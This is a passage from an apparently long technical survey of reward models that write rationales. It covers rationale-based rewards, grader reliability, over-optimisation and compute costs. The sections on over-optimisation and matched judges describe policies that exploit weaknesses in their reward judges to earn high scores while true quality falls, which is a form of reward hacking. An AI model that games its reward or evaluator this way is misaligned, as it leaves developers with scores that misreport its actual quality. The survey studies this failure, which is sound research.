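A rationale's overall score is the geometric mean of its individual scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63. For each comparison, the researchers sampled eight judgements from GPT-4o and Qwen3 8B. If all eight reached the correct verdict, training on outcomes alone would have had no basis for preferring one over another. The researchers instead paired the best rationale with the worst, if their scores differed enough, and trained the judge to prefer the better one. About 3,000 of the 8,000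 training pairs came from such cases.

RightDiff, by Chen and colleagues, rewards a model for finding the differences that should decide which answer is better. A larger model prepares a reference for each comparison. It lists the differences, marks each as material or immaterial, then writes criteria from that list without seeing the full answers, which makes it harder to invent criteria that favour a particular answer. The model being trained is rewarded for the share of reference points it matches, but gets zero if its verdict is wrong. If the reference has three points, only the model's first three claims count, so it can't raise its reward by adding more.

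The table compares the methods with outcome-only training on the same base models. It omits RightDiff because RightDiff's benchmark scores reflect its whole design and give little evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

| Source | What the extra signal favours | Base models | Gain over outcome-only, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Human points, with the important ones first | Qwen3 14B, 30B-A3B | RM-Bench +3.1, +2.2; JudgeBench +9.1, +6.3 |
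| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Similarity to a human critique, or a prediction of it | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Average of seven tests +1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Points learned from human critiques | Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 12B | Average of seven tests +3.3, +2.9 |
| Lai and colleagues | Agreement with a reference rationale | Qwen3 8B, 14B | Average of three tests +0.2, +1.6 |
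| *Judging the Justification* | Sound, complete and sufficient arguments | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | RM-Bench +3.7, +2.7; JudgeBench +3.5, +3.7 |

(The published average for RM-NLHF implies a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven scores behind it average to 1.9.)

Li and colleagues also retested two of the earlier rewards, with less encouraging results. Compared with outcome-only training, RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points with Qwen3 and lost 0.2 with Gemma, while the rationale consistency reward lost 0.1 points with Qwen3 and 0.8 with Gemma. The comparison puts the consistency reward at a disadvantage, because it needs human critiques and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, while the outcome-only baseline used all of them. It still came within a point of the baseline, which suggests that the critiques helped.

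Rewarding reasons on only part of the data does not seem to help. In the RM-NLHF experiments, a model that received the bonus only on pairs with human critiques did worse than one trained on verdicts alone. Gemma 3 12B, trained with EnGRICH under a similar restriction, averaged 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training and about three points below the full method. The model that lists the points also needs continued training. When Li and colleagues froze it after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%.

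Rewarding the content of the rationale adds time only to training, because the finished judge works without the grader. RM-NLHF lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Agreement with human choices

Three of the studies include tests labelled by people. The table shows the gain over outcome-only training in percentage points:

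| Test | RM-NLHF 7B | EnGRICH 4B | EnGRICH 12B | R-Align 8B | R-Align 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +2.6 | +1.9 | +1.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| LitBench | +0.4 | +2.4 | +2.9 | – | – |
| PPE, human half | – | – | – | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The human reasons used in training also came from HelpSteer3, so the gains there may partly reflect familiarity with its annotators' standards. The results on PPE are more informative. R-Align reduced the share of correct verdicts with flawed rationales from 47.4% to 34.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 45.7% to 26.9% for the 14-billion one, but the models did not agree with human voters more often.

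EnGRICH's gains on LitBench are the best sign that supervising a reward model's rationales can help it judge matters of taste. Its higher score, 69.6%, is well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached with a scalar model, although their model was trained only on Reddit stories, while EnGRICH's training data covered many kinds of task.

### Are people's stated reasons the right target?

Annotators may not know why they preferred an answer. In one study, students who analysed why they liked or disliked different jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who didn't. Annotators who have to justify a choice may likewise pick the answer whose merits are easiest to explain. Rewarding a model for matching their stated reasons could then train it to repeat rationalisations.

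The gains on JudgeBench show that annotators' stated reasons contain useful information about errors, whether or not those reasons caused their choices. If an annotator disliked an answer's tone but wrote that the answer broke the length limit, that remark can still teach a model to count characters. This argument is weaker for matters of taste, where there is no independent fact for the stated reason to describe.

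*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that asking annotators for reasons makes them more careful and their labels more reliable. That may be true, but having to explain a choice in writing could also change what they prefer. A model trained on their labels may therefore be worse at predicting quick votes made without explanation.

The cleaned reasons also leave out disagreement, because GPT-5 ignored points on which the annotators contradicted one another. For the creative-writing test, the researchers started with 350 examples, each with three annotators, and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. People's reasons are most likely to diverge when they judge writing, but the test excludes many of the cases where they did.

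Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid justifications, and that scoring rationales against one reference could penalise the others. They argue that the reasons must be fairly objective, because strong models' rationales usually match the reference. GPT-5 with thinking gave a mismatched rationale for only 3% to 12% of its correct verdicts, which supports their argument. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 2% to 6% is weaker evidence, because that model also wrote the references and judged the matches.

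### Can a language model grade the reasons?

All these methods use language models to grade rationales, so they depend partly on how accurate the grader is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested graders on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand as right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was right, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large for both models, apparently because comparing two texts is easier than judging a critique from scratch.

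In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, two graders gave almost identical rationale consistency scores (R² = 0.983). The rankings are therefore unlikely to depend on one grader's errors, though both graders could make the same ones. Lai and colleagues used a cheaper grader for training than for testing, and its decisions matched those of Gemini 3 Pro with an F1 of 84% to 91%. They also checked Gemini's decisions against those of human annotators.

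A model in training can learn to exploit whatever its grader overlooks. RM-NLHF found that scoring critiques by recall, which counts how many human arguments a critique covers and ignores everything else in it, encouraged this. One-to-one matching, average precision and RightDiff's limit on claims all make it harder to score well with long or vague lists. Decision certificates have no human reference to constrain the grader, and their paper acknowledges that the grader's biases can affect which issues it treats as important.

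### Better reasons or a better style?

A model could also earn the reward by imitating the style of good critiques. The human points in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* encourage fault-finding, because GPT-5 was told to keep only faults and ignore neutral remarks. After training with the rationale reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. Better comparison probably explains some of that fall, but a model that learned only to find fault would also stop praising. The vocabulary in RM-NLHF shifted similarly, with "incorrect" and "unusable" becoming more common and "comprehensive" and "clear" less common.

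Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other judges. They also had two other language models revise answers using each judge's critiques. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques, which would be unlikely if those critiques had only become more critical in tone.

*Judging the Justification* has the strongest control. The researchers made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed to match. With certificate training, the Llama judge's rate of correct updates rose from 64.5% to 88.9%, and the share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. Style alone wouldn't produce this, because the rationale has to follow the content of the answer. The researchers note that the test doesn't show that the rationale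 describes how the model reached its verdict.

These judges had never trained on human reasons, yet their rationales also matched more of the human points from HelpSteer3. Adding training pairs in which both rationales reached the same correct verdict raised that score from 0.221 to 0.262. It also raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that the judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Some of the RM-Bench gain may come from simply having more training pairs.

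A further control would reward a model for matching human reasons written for a different pair. If the reward model gained as much from these mismatched reasons as from the real ones, style would explain the gain better than content. Just and colleagues did something similar when they trained a policy on explanations shuffled between pairs, and it did far worse.

### When the verdicts barely change

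Better rationales could matter even if the judge's benchmark accuracy stays the same, because a policy in training can exploit the judge's shortcuts. Lai and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen3 8B policy with different reward models and averaging its scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation. The policy averaged 53.9% before this training.

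| Reward model | 8B version | 14B version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with no further training | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| Outcome-only training | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| R-Align | 59.7% | 61.7% |

Policies trained with R-Align's 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 14B judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher, respectively, than those trained with the outcome-only judges, although the 8B judges differed in accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark. Compared with using Qwen3 as the judge without further training, outcome-only training made the policy half a point worse at 8B and 0.3 points better at 14B. About two thirds of R-Align's advantage at 8B, and about half at 14B, comes from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two conversation tests that language models grade. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy's score fell from 32.0% to 26.9% with R-Align's 8B judge, compared with 30.3% with the outcome-only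 judge.

Lai and colleagues also compared the policies' average scores with two measures of their reward models on HelpSteer3. The correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the share of verdicts that were correct and had matching reasons. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, several of them versions of the same Qwen3 models. Their accuracies all lie between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes it hard for accuracy to predict the policies' scores.

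## Do models trained on a reasoning reward model's scores turn out better?

A more accurate reward model can still produce a worse policy. Benchmarks test reward models on answers collected in advance, but training shifts the policy's answers towards whatever the reward model overrates. In a matched test from March 2026, policies trained with reasoning judges earned much higher scores than policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but the high scores did not reflect better answers. Results from image generation are more encouraging but less well controlled.

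Some earlier results already suggested that a reward model's benchmark performance can differ from its usefulness in training. Critique-out-Loud's lead over a scalar model was much smaller in best-of-16 selection than on RewardBench. Think-RM's long rationales gave no clear advantage over short ones in policy training. R-Align's 8B judge produced better policies, although its verdicts barely changed.

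### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose a reward model judges ordinary answers well but gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the fault hardly affects benchmark accuracy. Best-of-16 sampling, however, will select one for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling will select one for 63%.

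Reinforcement learning also makes highly scored answers more common. A training step with 128 prompts and eight answers to each contains about one of these bad answers. GRPO gives it the largest advantage in its group, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to produce another. Such answers become more common in later steps and can eventually make up most of the policy's output.

### Over-optimisation

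*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true quality falls as the reward model's score rises. It treats this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller scalar reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how both the smaller models and the gold model scored the results.

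They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. For simplicity, the training score grows in proportion to *d*, though Gao and colleagues observed this only roughly.

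| Answers sampled per prompt | *d* | Score from the reward model used in training | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the third column has no sign that anything went wrong after the third row.

Random errors alone don't produce the fall. If the reward model's score is the true quality *X* plus independent, normally distributed noise *Z*, both with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

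$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

Suppose the noise in a reward model's scores has half the variance of the answers' true quality. The model then picks the better of two random answers 80% of the time, and an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. That score is too high, but expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls as scores rise only if the model's errors grow in the region the policy moves into, as with the rare bad answers above. Accuracy on random pairs doesn't show whether quality will keep rising or start to fall.

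Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. They also found weak evidence that two scalar models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. That would make loss on held-out pairs a fair guide to robustness within one family of models, but their experiments didn't include reward models that write rationales.

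Accuracy does matter when it is low. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, untrained generative judges picked the answer people preferred only 43% to 52% of the time. Using one as the reward source made the policy worse. Giving the same untrained judge human annotations for each prompt made it the best reward source in the study.

### Matched judges in policy training

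*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied Gao and colleagues' design to judges that reason. The gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to high reasoning effort. It gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and these scores provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built from Qwen3.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to the gold score *s*:

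$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gives a score of 5 when the gold score is 7 earns a reward of 0.95, while an invalid score earns −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, reducing malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then trained three policies, built from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had never seen. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 further prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers alongside the results for its policies. Agreement is measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

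| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Shows the same over-optimisation |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Never becomes high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Never becomes high |
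| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers poorly predicted how well the policies trained on its scores would do. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its policies' gold scores collapsed while those of the 4B judge's policies kept improving. The training scores didn't reveal the collapse, because nearly all the policies earned close to the maximum from the judge that trained them. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy didn't prevent it either, which matches what Gao and colleagues found.

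The rubric experiment tested whether the gold judge's criteria could replace its reasoning. The gold judge wrote a list of points to check for every prompt, and the 14B judge received this list both during its own training and when scoring the policies. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3 14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest of any judge in the table, but the policies trained on the judge's scores still over-optimised.

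The high gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently exploited weaknesses in the judges to earn its scores. They tried rewording the gold judge's instructions, but this did not fix the problem. Another judge, GPT-4.1, also preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. By that measure, the 8-billion-parameter policy ranked above Gemini 2.5. High scores from language-model judges are therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, and this applies to Think-RM's policy results and much of R-Align's advantage.

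Having the judge write reasons was not enough to produce policies with high gold scores. The 4B judge that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone scored within a point of its counterpart on fixed answers, yet policies trained with it followed the same pattern as those trained with non-reasoning judges. The successful judges had all been trained on the gold judge's own reasoning, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that supervising the reasoning process matters. The results also fit a less favourable explanation. By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the small judges may have acquired its weaknesses, so that an answer that exploited one also exploited the other, and the gold score would no longer be an independent check.

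On that reading, policies trained with both kinds of judge over-optimised, but this was visible in the gold score only for those trained with non-reasoning judges. A developer could have stopped those runs near their peak. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which looked like success.

Two other results suggest that reasoning may still give some protection against over-optimisation. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, and then declined less. Policies also improved when the judges reasoned for longer. Judges trained to write about 43 tokens led to severe over-optimisation, those that wrote about 200 gave better policies, and those that wrote about 980 gave the highest gold scores. But the gold judge supplied these measurements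 too, and human ratings of the policies at several stages would be needed to tell whether reasoning reduces over-optimisation or the reasoning judges miss the same flaws as the gold judge.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) makes a similar comparison using *LitBench*'s story preferences. Its gold judge agrees with Reddit readers' votes 79% of the time. Judges that think first matched the gold judge's preferences more often than answer-only judges did at every size tested. This reverses the original LitBench result, possibly because the original rationale models learned by imitation. In the newer paper, imitating a larger model's thinking reached 64.7% and STaR reached 60.7%, compared with 60.0% for an untrained judge and 83.2% for GRPO.

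Again, the judges' accuracy did not determine which was better for training. One policy learned from a trained 4B thinking judge and another from an untrained one. The policy with the lower gold score overtook the other late in the run, so which judge ranked higher depended on when training stopped.

### A test in image generation

Over-optimisation is easier to see in generated images. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes reward scores that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated.

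In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to critique an image before scoring it. They first told a 32-billion-parameter teacher model which image people had chosen and had it explain each choice. They then showed the teacher only its explanation and kept the 72% of explanations from which it could recover the choice. The 8B model learned to write such critiques without being told the choice, and to score single images from 1 to 4 on qualities such as faithfulness to the request and physical realism. The reward was the average of those scores.

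They trained three image generators with this reward model, with a scalar one called MultiReward, and with the teacher itself as an untrained judge. The scores come from UniGenBench++, a test of how well images match their prompts:

| Generator | Before training | Scalar reward | Untrained 32B reasoning judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.7 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
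| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |

Training on the scalar reward made two of the three generators worse, and Wang and colleagues show that its score rose while image quality visibly declined. With RationalRewards, the reward and the test results rose together. They attribute this to the critique, since a model that must justify each score is less able to inflate it.

The size of the lead is uncertain. The overall scores before training equal the averages of ten category scores, but the overall scores for RationalRewards are 1.5 to 4.8 points higher than their category averages. Recalculating the overall scores from the categories reduces RationalRewards' lead over the scalar reward from 7.0–10.2 points to 5.5–7.9, which is still large. But the two reward models also differ in base model and training data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the critique.

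A control for plain distillation addresses part of this problem. The same 8B base model learned from the same teacher and the same amount of data, but the human choices didn't guide the teacher's explanations. This version was 4.7 to 17.3 points less accurate than RationalRewards at predicting preferences across five tests, so access to a larger teacher doesn't explain RationalRewards' accuracy. Human labels might, because they shaped RationalRewards' explanations but apparently not the control's. A scalar model trained on the same labels would separate the value of the labels from that of the critiques. The control also covers only fixed pairs, since Wang and colleagues didn't use the distilled model to train a generator.

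A reward model that writes critiques can use its critique of an image to revise the prompt, which a score alone wouldn't allow, and the generator then makes a new image. For the image editor Flux.1 Kontext, this raised the score on an editing benchmark from 3.52 to 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.84 from reinforcement learning. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model that scored 4.01 had also received that training.

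### What developers chose

Nvidia has published reports on both kinds of reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a scalar one with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They chose a large model because scalar models built from Qwen2.5 rose from 92.0% on RewardBench at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at 72 billion, and the larger ones were less influenced by style and handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better.

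A scalar reward model did not benefit from a base model that had learned to reason. Qwen3 14B reached at most 91.7%, compared with 93.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data could make training unstable or collapse, so they used only prompts similar to that data. They also left out mathematics because including it lowered the policy's score on a competition test by 2%. Training on human preferences made the policy worse at following precise instructions, which they suggest a large generative reward model might fix.

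*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. The report justifies this choice by citing earlier research that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, which reduces the risk that a policy exploits them.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the successor to Nemotron-Cascade, also switched to a reasoning reward model, built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. Its training also rewards shorter answers of equal quality. These reports show one company moving towards reward models that reason, and they don't cover other developers. The systems also differ in too many other ways to show that the change improved the policies.

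### The cost of judging every answer

Nemotron-Cascade's preference training ran for about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, which gave roughly 820,000 answers to score. If a reasoning judge wrote 980 tokens about each answer, as Liu and colleagues' 8B judge did, it would write about 800 million tokens over the run. Comparing every pair of answers would take 28 judgements per prompt instead of eight, bringing the total to about 2.8 billion tokens, or twice that if the judge compared each pair in both orders.

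Liu and colleagues used half of their 64 GPUs to serve the judge and the other half to train the policy, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long on the same machines. RationalRewards needed eight of its sixteen GPUs for the reward model.

The computation required also limits how well a judge can reason during training. To limit computation, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses one rationale for each ordering of a pair, which rules out voting over many rationales. Voting accounted for most of STaR-DPO's lead on RewardBench.

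A reasoning judge can still need less computation than a large scalar model. Computation is roughly proportional to parameter count times the number of tokens processed. For a prompt and answer of 2,000 tokens, a 72B scalar model needs 72 × 2,000 = 144,000 units, while an 8B judge that also writes 980 tokens needs 8 × 2,980 ≈ 24,000, about a sixth as much. The judge may still take longer to return its scores.
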